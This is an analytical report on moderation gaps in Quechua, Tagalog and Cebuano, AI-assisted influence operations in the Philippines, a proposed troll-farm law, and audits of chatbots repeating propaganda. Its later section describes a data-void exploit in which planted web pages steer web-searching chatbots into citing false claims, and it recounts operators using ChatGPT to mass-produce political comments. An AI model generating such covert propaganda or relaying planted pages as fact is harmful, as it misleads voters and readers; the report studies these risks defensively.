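The clearest sign of weaker enforcement is in Quechua. Some users said that when they expected a platform to remove a post in Spanish, they wrote it in Quechua instead, because Quechua posts often went unmoderated. Former reviewers said their instructions were in Spanish, which plausibly explains the weaker enforcement. They said they sometimes left harmful Quechua posts up because the offensive words had no Spanish equivalent to base a decision on. One company representative also said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish before reviewing them.

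Forty-two per cent of Quechua respondents had still had content removed, but many of them also post in Spanish, and the survey doesn't separate removals by the language of the post. The interviews show that some users have noticed the gap in Quechua moderation and make use of it, but not how much harmful material gets through. Someone running an influence operation could do the same, though the posts would reach only people who read Quechua.

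A platform can make both kinds of mistake with the same user. One person repeatedly reported harassing messages, but the platform left them up. When that person posted screenshots of the messages, the platform removed the screenshots. Chat models made a similar error with quoted insults in the Tagalog hate speech tests.

### Scarce data or company choices?

Platform representatives told Elswah and colleagues that automated tools for low-resource languages are difficult and expensive to build because training data is scarce. This is partly true, but companies also influence how much data is available and who can use it. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts, most of whom worked on the same four languages. Many blamed company decisions as well as a shortage of data.

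Platforms already have huge numbers of posts in these languages, but they have made it harder for outside researchers to study those posts. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, and several companies have blocked software that collects posts automatically. Interviewees also criticised TikTok for limiting its research access to the US and Europe, which would exclude a university in Manila.

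Old datasets are a poor substitute because hateful language changes. A researcher in Tanzania said people spread hatred around the 2007–08 Kenyan election with the word "madoadoa" ("spots"). By the 2022 election, they were using a phrase from a popular song. A classifier trained only on the older word would miss the newer phrase.

Money also affects how well platforms moderate these languages. One interviewee who had worked at Meta said that its trust and safety team put the US first because Western markets brought in most of the revenue. Shahid and colleagues also cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87 per cent of its misinformation budget on the US, home to about 10 per cent of its users, though that figure may no longer hold. Small companies and contractors said that large technology firms wanted their tools and datasets without paying for them.

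More data alone would not fix software designed around English. Some programs are meant to reduce each word to its root, but one of them turned a Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the word for "sprout". Tagalog and Cebuano also build words by adding parts to a root, so similar errors are possible. Data collection tools often misclassify mixed-language posts in the Latin alphabet as English, which could be a problem for Taglish. Platforms also rely heavily on captions, subtitles and transcripts to moderate videos, so transcription errors can lead to moderation errors.

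The two studies are not fully independent, because they share an author and cover the same languages. Researchers who want more data and funding also have an interest in saying that companies should provide them. Still, the researchers' complaint fits the evidence from Tagalog. Training data that included a few thousand labelled tweets helped open-weight models detect hate speech in that language, and Meta could surely afford to label that many posts.

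### Red-tagging on Facebook

Red-tagging means publicly accusing people of being communist rebels or of working for them. Philippine officials, soldiers and police have used it against students, journalists and human rights groups. Amnesty International's *I Turned My Fear into Courage* (2024) draws on Facebook posts and ads, letters from Meta, and interviews with 41 young activists.

The most useful figure comes from Karapatan, a Philippine human rights organisation, which told Amnesty in July 2024 that 41 per cent of the red-tagging posts it had reported to Meta since 2020 were still online. Amnesty doesn't give the total number of posts, and Karapatan and Meta may disagree about which of them broke the rules. The people who posted the other 59 per cent may have deleted some of them. Even so, 41 per cent is a lot to remain online when the reports came from a well-known organisation that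 already had contacts at Meta.

Meta also accepted money to show red-tagging to more people. One account ran close to 150 ads, and at least 23 of them claimed that progressive groups were fronts for terrorists. Its ads could reach as many as six or seven thousand users at a time for less than four US dollars. Meta says it relies mainly on automated technology to review ads.

In two cases, Meta removed an ad from this account but later approved an identical copy. Software can match a copy to a removed ad without understanding the language, so language is a poor explanation for this failure. Red-tagging also often uses English phrases such as "communist front", so a reviewer may need to know Philippine politics more than Philippine languages to recognise it.

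Meta may also have removed too much. Two former editors of *Sinag*, a student publication, said its Facebook page was suspended for a month after it covered a rally where some people carried posters supporting the communist New People's Army. In January 2023, two other student publications reported losing posts about the death of the Communist Party's founder. A classifier that treats every mention of the rebels as support for them could make this mistake in any language.

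Meta replied that the student pages were not currently restricted, and that its automated systems can flag harmless posts by mistake. It said it doesn't record a separate removal rate for red-tagging because it checks red-tagging against several rules, including one against exposing members of at-risk groups. Without such a rate, Meta will find it hard to show that its measures work. Yet in 2023 it described its work to increase its capacity to deal with red-tagging as "complete".

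Meta also said its local partners had sent fewer reports of red-tagging from 2022 onwards. That could mean there was less red-tagging, but Amnesty International suggests that activists may have given up reporting it. Several of those it interviewed thought reporting posts was useless.

The harm these posts cause is difficult to measure. Article One, a consulting firm hired by Meta, examined 20 cases with Meta and found no conclusive evidence that red-tagging on Facebook alone was correlated with imminent arrest or murder. But it called red-tagging an urgent and severe threat because several people had been killed after facing such accusations both online and offline. In Amnesty International's *Philippines* (2025), a summary of a later study, activists aged 18 to 24 describe a climate of fear that discourages young people from speaking out.

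### How many reviewers read Tagalog or Cebuano?

Meta told Amnesty International in August 2024 that it had human reviewers for Filipino and Cebuano, but did not say how many when asked. The Philippines has about 170 languages. Amnesty concluded that Meta had no reviewers for the others, including Ilocano, a major language of northern Luzon.

European transparency reports provide little evidence on this question. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish the number of reviewers they have for each official EU language, along with accuracy figures for their automated tools. This covers Spanish and English but not Quechua, Tagalog, Cebuano, Kiswahili or Tamil, so platforms can comply without revealing whether they have enough reviewers for those last five.

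A headcount would also be hard to interpret without knowing how many posts the reviewers have to review. Twenty people might be enough for Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but far too few for Cebuano, which has some 20 million. The hours spent on each language matter too, since a reviewer may spend most of the day on English posts.

The European reports suggest that Facebook's moderation relies heavily on software. In one cited by Amnesty International, Facebook removed 2.8 million items as hate speech in the European Economic Area between April and September 2023, 2.6 million of them (93 per cent) with automated tools. If the share is anywhere near as high in the Philippines, the quality of Meta's Tagalog and Cebuano classifiers probably matters more than the number of its reviewers. Public test results for those classifiers are hard to find.

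### Will Meta keep its Philippine fact-checkers?

Fact-checkers can make up for some weaknesses of classifiers and reviewers because they know the country and its languages. Meta's partners in the Philippines are Agence France-Presse, Rappler and Vera Files, according to GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster. These partners choose posts themselves or take them from Meta's queue. When they rate a post as false, altered or partly false, Meta adds a notice and may show the post to fewer people.

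Meta exempts politicians' speech from this system, so a fact-checker can't use it to challenge an official who red-tags someone. The partners also face far more posts than they can check. Agence France-Presse alone checked more than 30 false or misleading claims about Duterte's arrest, but none of the partners checked the video from Serbia. A rating may also come too late to reduce the incentive to post disinformation. Docot (2026) argues in *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* that Meta pays creators for views and engagement, so someone can earn money from AI-generated disinformation before a fact-checker responds.

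It is unclear how long Meta's fact-checking programme in the Philippines will last. In January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending fact-checking in the US, but it told Vera Files that their agreement for that year was unchanged (Tordesillas, 2025, *No letup in truth telling for VERA Files*). That April, Meta's representatives described the programme to a Philippine House committee as a critical defence against disinformation (Flores, 2025, *Meta boasts ties with Philippine fact-checkers*). The Oversight Board's decision on the Duterte video still lists the Philippines among the countries with fact-checking partners.

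By September 2026, however, Meta was testing a possible replacement for traditional fact-checking in 16 Latin American countries. The system, Community Notes, lets users write notes that add context to misleading posts. Bell reported that Meta was suggesting it could stop working with traditional fact-checkers (*Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, 2026). The Oversight Board urged Meta to keep both (*Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, The Straits Times, 2026). Meta's plans for the Philippines remain uncertain.

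Community Notes could work badly in a language with few contributors. Meta publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. A note on a Cebuano post would therefore need enough volunteers who read Cebuano and hold different political views. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* warns that coordinated disinformation networks could abuse the system. Such networks would probably find a small group of volunteers easier to infiltrate.

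Meta asked the Board which countries it should leave out of any expansion of Community Notes. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) suggests considering press freedom, digital literacy and several other factors. Language is not on the list, though Meta says the list is incomplete. Meta also says notes would not replace its rules for removing the most dangerous misinformation. But those rules don't cover most false political posts, so losing fact-checkers would matter most for those posts.

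Even if Meta continues the programme, its partners may have less money. VERA Files' *Global fact checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* describes the effects of the sudden end of US foreign aid and of political pressure on American technology companies to spend less on fact-checking. The next Philippine presidential election is in 2028.

### Local reviewers and local rules

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, relies mostly on people rather than software to moderate Kiswahili posts, and it adapts its moderation to each country's language, culture and laws. Elswah and colleagues found that users seemed satisfied with this approach. But JamiiForums has only about three million users, while estimates of the number of Facebook profiles in the Philippines in 2022 ranged from 84 to 95 million. Facebook could not check posts there in the same way without employing far more people.

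Local rules are riskier than local reviewers because rules that follow local norms can make it harder for people to challenge those norms. TikTok varies some of its rules by country. It has allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but has banned the same content from Tanzania. The risk is clearer at an Indian social media company that removes criticism of the philosopher Periyar in Tamil but allows it in other Indian languages.

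US platforms defended their more uniform rules to Elswah and colleagues by saying that applying the same rules everywhere treats users equally and gives governments less room to demand exceptions. It isn't clear how well this works, since governments can still pressure companies in private. Uniform rules can also miss local forms of abuse. Tamil users complained that platforms allowed caste-based harassment because their American rules did not mention it.

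Following the government's view is risky in the Philippines, where the authorities have used the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020 against young activists and officials have called legal student groups terrorist fronts, a practice known as red-tagging. A platform that adopted those judgements as its local rules could remove the students' posts and leave the red-tagging online.

A platform can hire Cebuano and Ilocano speakers without letting the government decide what they remove. It could keep its rules against red-tagging, use local experts to identify the phrases and accusations used to red-tag people, and publish any government requests to remove posts. Reviewers who live in the country might still face threats, especially if they take down posts by the police or the army. Sending those cases to a team abroad would reduce the pressure, as long as the team includes people who can read the posts.

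## How have influence operations used AI in the Philippines and in other low-resource languages?

Influence operations in the Philippines have used AI to write short political comments, make images and plan campaigns. The documented AI-written text about Philippine politics is in English or Taglish, and published cases in Cebuano are hard to find. Most of this material drew little response from real people. One of the best-documented campaigns, which a Manila firm allegedly ran for the Chinese embassy, seems to have relied on paid staff instead of AI.

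| Operation | Whom it favoured | Language | Known use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Five (2025) | President Marcos | English and Taglish | Comments, sales pitches, analysis of posts, themes for replies |
| State-aligned Facebook network (2026) | The state, against left-wing activists | No breakdown; page names in English and Tagalog | Images |
| Spamouflage on Facebook (2025–26) | Vice President Duterte and China | No breakdown; quoted comments in English | Images |
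| Nine-emdash Line (2025) | China | English on the Philippines, Cantonese on Hong Kong | Posts, research, advice on gaining an audience |
| InfinitUs (from 2023) | China | Unclear | None known |

### A marketing firm's Taglish comments

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts connected to Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing company. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) describes three ways the operators used the chatbot. They had it analyse social media posts about political events, especially those involving President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large batches of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer, in English and Taglish. They also had it produce sales pitches and statistics about the campaign, probably for a current client and future ones.

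According to the pitches, the firm had set up five TikTok channels to promote Marcos's agenda. The channels began posting in mid-February 2025, about three months before the midterm elections, and all five carried the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other TikTok accounts posted the AI-written comments under the videos. On Facebook, the comments appeared under news stories from mainstream outlets such as ABS-CBN, which had no apparent connection to the campaign. Most of the comments praised Marcos or criticised Vice President Sara Duterte, his running mate in 2022 and now his rival.

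OpenAI does not name the client, and the content alone doesn't show that Marcos or his office paid for it. The accounts also produced ordinary marketing copy, as one would expect from a PR firm with several clients. After the ban, the operators apparently tried several times to get back onto ChatGPT.

The operation posted at least thousands of comments. Most of those that OpenAI found got no replies, likes or shares, and none got more than single digits of any of these. However, the operators' stated aim on Facebook was to flood the comment sections, which can influence people who don't engage with the comments. Someone who reads a news story and sees mostly praise for the president underneath may conclude that the public supports him. OpenAI judged the flooding partly successful at best.

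### What the Breakout Scale measures

OpenAI placed High Five in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far their content spreads. Ben Nimmo, who later investigated such operations at OpenAI, published the scale in 2020. "Breakout" means that content spreads beyond the accounts and communities where the operators planted it. The six categories are roughly:

| Category | How far the operation gets |
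|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout |
| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with it |
| 3 | Several platforms with repeated breakout |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick up the content |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

High Five used two platforms, and there was little evidence that real people shared its comments widely, which fits Category 2.

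The scale is useful for comparing how far operations spread, but it doesn't measure whether they persuaded anyone, such as whether people who saw friendly comments about Marcos thought better of him afterwards. OpenAI also has an interest in low ratings for operations that used its own product. Its report *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) says that its services had not significantly increased the audience of the operations it had found by then. Outsiders can check public engagement counts, but only OpenAI can see the prompts, so outsiders have to trust the company about which posts came from its models.

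In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), Nimmo gave a plausible reason for the low engagement. He said AI helps operators write more and translate better, but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a credible way. By comparison, a Chinese network in the Philippines that Facebook removed in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, had 155 accounts and 130,000 followers, according to *Have you come across pro-China propaganda* (2025), a guide by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism. High Five could produce comments with far less effort, but it had no comparable audience.

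### Two networks on the same Facebook pages

In June 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported on two networks of fake accounts that were commenting on the same Facebook posts. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* describes one as aligned with the Philippine state. The other is part of Spamouflage, a pro-China network that the research firm Graphika first identified in 2019 and that Meta has attributed to Chinese law enforcement.

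The state-aligned accounts and the Chinese accounts both targeted pages run by left-wing activists, including the League of Filipino Students and the labour federation Kilusang Mayo Uno. The state-aligned accounts red-tagged the activists, accusing them of working for the communist rebels. The Chinese accounts used the same comment sections to attack Marcos and promote Sara Duterte. DFRLab found no sign that the two groups of accounts were working together.

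The state-aligned network targeted 27 activist pages with formulaic comments, infographics and AI-generated images. It was especially active after 19 April 2026, when soldiers killed two university students in a clash with rebels. The army says everyone killed was a combatant, but student groups say the two were civilians. Between late February and late April, six pages appeared that promoted the same accusations. They had names such as "UPLB Perspective Exposed", which refers to a student publication. The six pages shared content, and largely the same accounts liked and reposted it.

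DFRLab concluded with moderate confidence that the army's 2nd Civil-Military Operations Battalion, or people affiliated with it, may be connected to this network or supporting it. The battalion works against the rebels in Southern Tagalog, a region south of Manila. The evidence is circumstantial:

| Evidence | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|
| The page of the battalion's 3rd Company follows two of the network's pages, which have fewer than 200 followers | The company may simply agree with them |
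| Accounts in the network reacted to posts on 2nd Company pages, one of which reposted a network page a day after it became active | The page that reposted it may not be official |
| Some accounts in the network follow a page that took part in a one-day campaign of identical anti-China posts on 31 October 2025 | This suggests coordination but doesn't identify the coordinator |
| The 1st Company's page is one of only 35 followers of an account from that campaign | Following an account is not the same as running it |
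| Some accounts show army uniforms or list the army as an employer | People can invent an employer, and many army units wear the same patch |

The most persuasive evidence is that army pages follow obscure accounts. An army company would be unlikely to come across a page with 35 followers unless someone there knew about it. The links in the other direction are weaker evidence, because people who dislike the rebels might well follow both anti-communist pages and their local army unit. All five items come from public Facebook activity, so they support each other less than five different kinds of evidence would.

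DFRLab does not claim that the armed forces as an institution ordered or approved the campaign. It also could not rule out that supporters of the battalion ran the accounts on their own, or that a private contractor ran them for the battalion. Payment records or Facebook's login data might show who ran the accounts, but outside researchers don't have them.

In its research on Spamouflage, DFRLab identified 50 profiles in the activists' comment sections. These profiles used some of the same hashtags as a larger Facebook network. That network posted some of the same AI-generated images as X accounts that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington research group, had identified as Spamouflage. Some of the 50 profiles had earlier posted about drug use in America or visa-free travel to China. Two displayed the logo of a Telegram shop that sells Facebook profiles, so the operators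 probably bought at least some of their accounts.

The operators knew enough about Philippine politics to name people in corruption stories, but many of their comments were clumsy. They posted about national leaders under tributes to the dead students, and one profile that joined in the mourning misspelt a student's name. A Facebook group that the network apparently took over shared a protest video, which real users ignored. Another profile called for more Molotov cocktails at protests in September 2025. A strict reading of the Breakout Scale puts such a call in Category 6, however few people saw it.

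DFRLab documents AI-generated images in both networks but does not show that AI wrote the comments. Many accounts posted identical text, which requires only copying and pasting. An image needs few words, so an operator can use the same one for speakers of Tagalog, Cebuano and English.

### English posts from China

OpenAI found AI-written text in a separate operation that it thinks came from China. *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) is named after China's "nine-dash line" claim in the South China Sea and the long dashes in the posts. The operators used ChatGPT to write English posts that accused Marcos of taking drugs and manipulating elections. They also produced posts in English about Vietnam's alleged damage to the sea and in Cantonese about Hong Kong's democracy movement. They posted most of the South China Sea material on X.

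The operators also used the chatbot for planning, asking it to find niche blogs and less regulated online forums, list common Tibetan names, and suggest how to start a TikTok challenge. It also drafted a TikTok post and recommended music and pictures. OpenAI noted that a search engine would have given similar results for the research, so AI probably saved the operators time without giving them new abilities.

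Some accounts shared a video that appeared to show Marcos taking drugs. The Philippine government has called the video a deepfake or digitally altered, and OpenAI's models did not make it. DFRLab recounts that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found Spamouflage spreading a deepfake of this kind in 2024. It also says the drug story came from Filipinos, so the Chinese accounts were amplifying a rumour that already had a local audience.

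The posts got little or no engagement, often only from other accounts in the operation, and OpenAI rated the operation Category 2. It resembled Spamouflage, but OpenAI found no technical link. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently discovered some of the X accounts, which kept posting after OpenAI banned the operators from ChatGPT. The operators could have switched to another model or gone back to writing posts themselves.

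OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes probable Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to write about American trade policy in English, Italian, Japanese and Chinese. It lists no Philippine languages, but one of the operators' X accounts had posted images of Marcos that Nine-emdash Line accounts had shared earlier. OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove that the same people ran both operations. It rated the campaign Category 1.

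### The paid commenters at InfinitUs

InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, a Chinese-owned firm in Manila, allegedly used fake accounts to run a campaign for the Chinese embassy. A Reuters investigation, published by Interaksyon as *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines*, found that the accounts praised the embassy's posts and amplified anti-American articles by Filipino writers, some of whom had received money from Beijing. Reuters drew on internal documents, the accounts themselves, and interviews with two former InfinitUs employees and two Philippine officials.

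The campaign became public in April 2025, during Senate hearings shortly before the midterm elections. Senator Francis Tolentino presented an August 2023 service agreement that promised "keyboard warriors", according to Asia News Network's *Philippine senate inquiry brings up China-funded 'troll farm'* (2025). The payments came to 930,000 pesos (Manila Bulletin's *Keyboard warriors for hire*, 2025), or roughly 16,000 US dollars. Robles reported that the embassy and InfinitUs strongly denied the accusations.

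Outside evidence supports at least part of the story. According to Graphika, "Vince Dimaano", one of the profiles Reuters had linked to the firm, posted business reviews nearly identical to those from two other suspected InfinitUs accounts. Internal documents reported by Rappler list about 300 Facebook accounts and 30 X accounts, run by a team of 11. That is about 30 accounts per person, which is manageable without AI if most of the work is liking posts and leaving short comments.

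When labour is this cheap, operators have less reason to use AI at all. A chatbot could write the comments faster, but someone still has to maintain the accounts, and a Filipino employee can write natural Taglish or Cebuano without help. AI would be more useful to an operator abroad who doesn't speak the languages.

In April 2026, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2026) reported that a coordinated network of fake accounts, helped by influencers who support the Dutertes, had amplified the Chinese embassy's criticism of the center's reporting. Influencers already have followers who trust them, so they offer the distribution that High Five and Nine-emdash Line lacked.

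### Cases in other low-resource languages

Operators elsewhere have used AI in low-resource languages, although some of the clearest examples are scams. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes both an influence operation and a scam. In "Sneer Review", accounts probably based in China generated comments in Urdu, English and Chinese, including attacks on a Pakistani activist. In "Wrong Number", scammers generated fake job offers in several languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. A later scam used chatbots to promote a fake dating service to young men in Indonesia, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models*.

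Other political operations aimed at Africa and South Asia have used larger languages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts that produced articles and comments about Ghana's 2024 presidential election, apparently in English. In early 2024, Meta removed a Chinese network whose accounts posed as Sikhs, posted mainly in English and Hindi rather than Punjabi, and used edited or AI-generated images. An Israeli operation that OpenAI disrupted that year also targeted India's elections, with articles, comments and fictitious personas partly written by AI.

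Scammers may have more reason than political operators to use a smaller language, because they have to talk with each victim and win that person's trust. A political operator can post in English and still reach journalists, officials and many urban voters. In the Philippines, a national campaign can reach a large audience with English and Taglish alone.

### Why are reported cases in Cebuano so hard to find?

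Influence operations that use AI to write in Cebuano could be rare. Local firms can hire Cebuano speakers cheaply, and foreign operators seem more interested in national politics, which Filipinos discuss largely in English and Tagalog. Awkward AI-written Cebuano may also deter operators.

Such operations could also exist without anyone having found them. The threat reports of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic cover only what each company's investigators looked for, recognised and chose to publish. An AI company sees the prompts on its own service but often not the resulting posts, and a platform can't see which tool produced a post. A ten-word comment is too short for anyone to tell reliably whether a person or a machine wrote it. Public researchers often start from known hashtags or accounts, so they are likely to find more of what they already know.

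Operators can also move between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that the same actor ran an operation that Anthropic disrupted and one that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings. If an operator runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company sees the prompts.

Poor knowledge of Cebuano is probably not the main obstacle to an AI company detecting misuse. Operators often write their instructions in a language they know well, as those behind "Tech and Tariffs" did in Chinese, and an English request for "200 Cebuano comments praising the governor" is suspicious regardless of the output. The scam in Swahili and Kinyarwanda also shows that OpenAI can catch misuse in low-resource languages. The lack of cases is therefore modest evidence that few people use ChatGPT for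 this purpose, but almost no evidence about the use of open-weight models.

Investigators could tell which explanation is right by looking for Cebuano operations whether or not they use AI. If they regularly found networks of fake Cebuano accounts with human writers but none with AI, AI use would probably be rare. If they found no Cebuano networks at all, poor detection would be the more likely explanation, since many firms in the country sell such services.

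### Elections in 2025 and 2026

The midterm elections of May 2025 took place during the feud between the Marcos and Duterte camps. High Five's channels were promoting Marcos by then, and senators had just accused the Chinese embassy of paying for fake accounts. No good evidence shows that either campaign changed a result. High Five's comments drew little attention, and the effect of InfinitUs's accounts on voters is unknown.

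On 24 September, Marcos signed a law that postponed village elections from 2 November 2026 to November 2028. The elections would have been a good opportunity to look for AI-written propaganda in regional languages, because candidates for village office campaign locally. *FACT CHECK* (VERA Files, 2026) gives the new date as 13 November, while *Marcos signs law postponing 2026 barangay, SK elections* (Ramirez, 2026) gives it as the first Monday of the month, which would be the 6th.

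People also posted false claims about the postponement. On 7 October, a Facebook user posted a video graphic in Filipino that claimed the Supreme Court had struck down the law. Another user shared a screenshot of the graphic with the court's logo. VERA Files found that the court had issued no such ruling, and later that month the election commission warned the public about fake news on the subject (Damicog (2026), in *Comelec warns public against fake news on 2026 BSKE*). In November the court upheld the law over a dissent by Justice Alfredo Benjamin Caguioa, who objected that repeated delays undermine voters' rights (Murcia (2026), in *Caguioa questions Supreme Court ruling upholding BSKE postponement*).

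A similar rumour had circulated before the first parliamentary election in Bangsamoro, a mainly Muslim autonomous region in Mindanao. *Misinformation tops list of challenges for Bangsamoro's historic election* (Cortez, 2026) reports that people there also claimed the Supreme Court had ordered a postponement, and that the election commission's chairman denied it. Neither rumour is evidence of an influence operation, and anyone can make a graphic with a court's logo in a few minutes without AI.

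### Would a law against troll farms help?

In May 2026, Melvin Matibag, director of the Philippines' National Bureau of Investigation, asked Congress for a law covering troll farms, fake accounts and deceptive AI content. He said existing law lets the bureau pursue online scams but gives it "no legal basis or legal cover to go after troll farms" (Escosio (2026), in *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*). The bureau had already removed more than 2,000 fake accounts under Matibag, and it works with Meta on removals.

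Eleven days later, on 3 June, the House of Representatives passed the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act by 286 votes to three, with seven abstentions. According to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026), the bill targets troll farms, bot networks and foreign-backed operations. It also covers AI-generated images, video and audio released without disclosure in order to mislead. People who knowingly spread false information with intent to cause public harm or threaten national security could get six to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to two million pesos.

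The bill might not cover much of what High Five did. Its rule on AI media applies to images, video and audio, while High Five's AI output was text. Its main offence requires false information, but comments praising the president or insulting the vice president are mostly opinion. High Five's deception was to present a marketing firm's comments as those of ordinary citizens. Prosecutors could perhaps use the bill's provisions on troll farms, depending on how courts read them.

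Journalists and lawyers worry more about who the law would be used against. *Fake news bill in Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that 67 newsrooms and more than 80 journalists signed a statement criticising the bill. Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, compared it with the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020, which also set a demanding test of intent but has since been used to prosecute government critics. Sandro Marcos, the bill's lead author and the president's son, called the concerns "actually very valid" but denied wanting to censor anyone. The bill exempts journalism, satire, criticism of government and academic work, but critics reply that people without press credentials would still be vulnerable.

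In CIVICUS Lens' *Responding to disinformation can't mean giving the government a mandate* (2026), Josalee Deinla of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers objects that individuals face prison under the bill, while platforms, which profit from spreading the material, face only administrative penalties and written warnings. Deinla also says the bill's definitions overlap. One includes "reckless disregard for the truth", whereas Cepeda says conviction requires actual knowledge that a statement is false. Deinla warns that the exemptions mostly work as defences after an investigation has begun, when the accused may already have lost work or spent time in detention.

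Some related proposals go further. According to Deinla, one Senate bill would let the justice department's cybercrime office order takedowns, including preventive ones. *More moves to regulate online disinformation* (Chua, 2026) notes that several bills would treat journalists as aggravating offenders and impose the maximum penalty on those found liable. The House bill was still waiting for Senate approval in September 2026. A leadership dispute in June had left the relevant committee without a chair.

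DFRLab's findings strengthen these objections. If people connected to an army unit did help run the red-tagging pages, the government would be enforcing the law against campaigns that include some of its own. A narrower law could require firms that run coordinated political accounts to disclose who pays them, regardless of whether the posts are true or written by AI. It would cover work like High Five and InfinitUs without requiring officials to decide what is true, but an independent body would still have to enforce it against the government's allies.

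## Do chatbots repeat more falsehood and propaganda in low-resource languages?

Chatbots repeat more falsehoods in some languages than in others, but the clearest evidence comes from Russian and Chinese, which have plenty of web text. In those languages, who publishes the text seems to matter most. There are also good reasons to expect more wrong answers in low-resource languages, and a study in Hausa gives some examples. None of the audits described below covers Tagalog or Cebuano.

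### How a data void reaches an answer

A data void forms when people ask about something that reliable sources haven't covered. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. After a shooting or an accident, people start searching before reporters have published much. Someone can also invent a term, publish pages that use it, and encourage others to look it up. In a low-resource language, a void can open on a subject that is well covered in other languages. For example, English-language reporters may have corrected a rumour about a mayor that nobody has corrected in Cebuano.

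A data void can affect a chatbot through its training text. If most of a model's training text about a subject in one language comes from a few sources, the model is likely to repeat their claims, often without being able to identify where they came from. It may also draw on its English training text, which can make its answers more accurate.

The other route is live web search, in which the chatbot turns a question into search queries, reads some of the results and writes a summary. A false page can therefore affect answers soon after a search engine lists it, with no retraining. The chatbot may cite the page, but the user doesn't see the full list of results, where they might have noticed a lack of reputable outlets and doubted the claim.

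Guerra and colleagues tested this route by identifying or creating 56 data voids, publishing one page for each, and then asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of answers, nearly always as a cited source. The rate rose to 42 per cent when they excluded pages on new sites that they had left search engines to find on their own. Only 27 per cent of the planted content that chatbots cited or used came with a warning, and asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly. The test assumed that users had already picked up the planted term or framing and included it in their question, so the rate for ordinary questions would be much lower.

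### The same questions in different languages

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data to AI developers, tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025). The failure rates were:

| Language | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55.0 |
| Chinese | 51.3 |
| Spanish | 48.0 |
| German | 43.3 |
| English | 43.0 |
| Italian | 38.7 |
| French | 34.3 |

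All seven languages are high-resource, and chatbots did worst in Russian even though it has much more web text than Italian. NewsGuard blames state-controlled media, which is plausible for Russian and Chinese but doesn't explain why Spanish came third. The rates also overstate how often the chatbots spread falsehoods, because NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts both false claims and non-responses as failures.

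A later audit counted only false information. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, asked 11 chatbots about ten false pro-China claims. When the questions resembled those of ordinary users, the chatbots repeated the claims 24 per cent of the time in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot rejected it in English but confirmed it in Mandarin, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

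The results for individual chatbots are less reliable because each got only 20 such questions per language. Meta AI's rise from 10 per cent in English to 25 per cent in Mandarin is a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly better in Mandarin than in English.

The subject of the question mattered at least as much as the language. These are the shares of answers with false information, in per cent:

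| Subject of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33 | 38 |
| The West | 15 | 25 |

Even in English, the chatbots were more than twice as likely to repeat a false claim about Taiwan as one about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets report Taiwan's local news, so Chinese state media dominate the sources. If that is right, asking a chatbot about Philippine provincial politics in English may be little more reliable than asking in Cebuano.

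Chatbots can also echo propaganda without stating anything provably false. Stock phrases from Chinese officials and state media appeared in 7 per cent of the English answers and 18 per cent of the Mandarin ones.

Language made much less difference in *Talking points*, a study of Russian sources from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18 per cent of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, ranging from 9 of 60 answers each in French and German to 12 of 60 each in Spanish and Italian. The wording of the question mattered more. The rate was 11 per cent for neutral questions and 24 per cent for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. However, a citation does not show that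 the chatbot endorsed the source. All five languages also have plenty of independent journalism about the war.

### Did Russia "groom" the chatbots?

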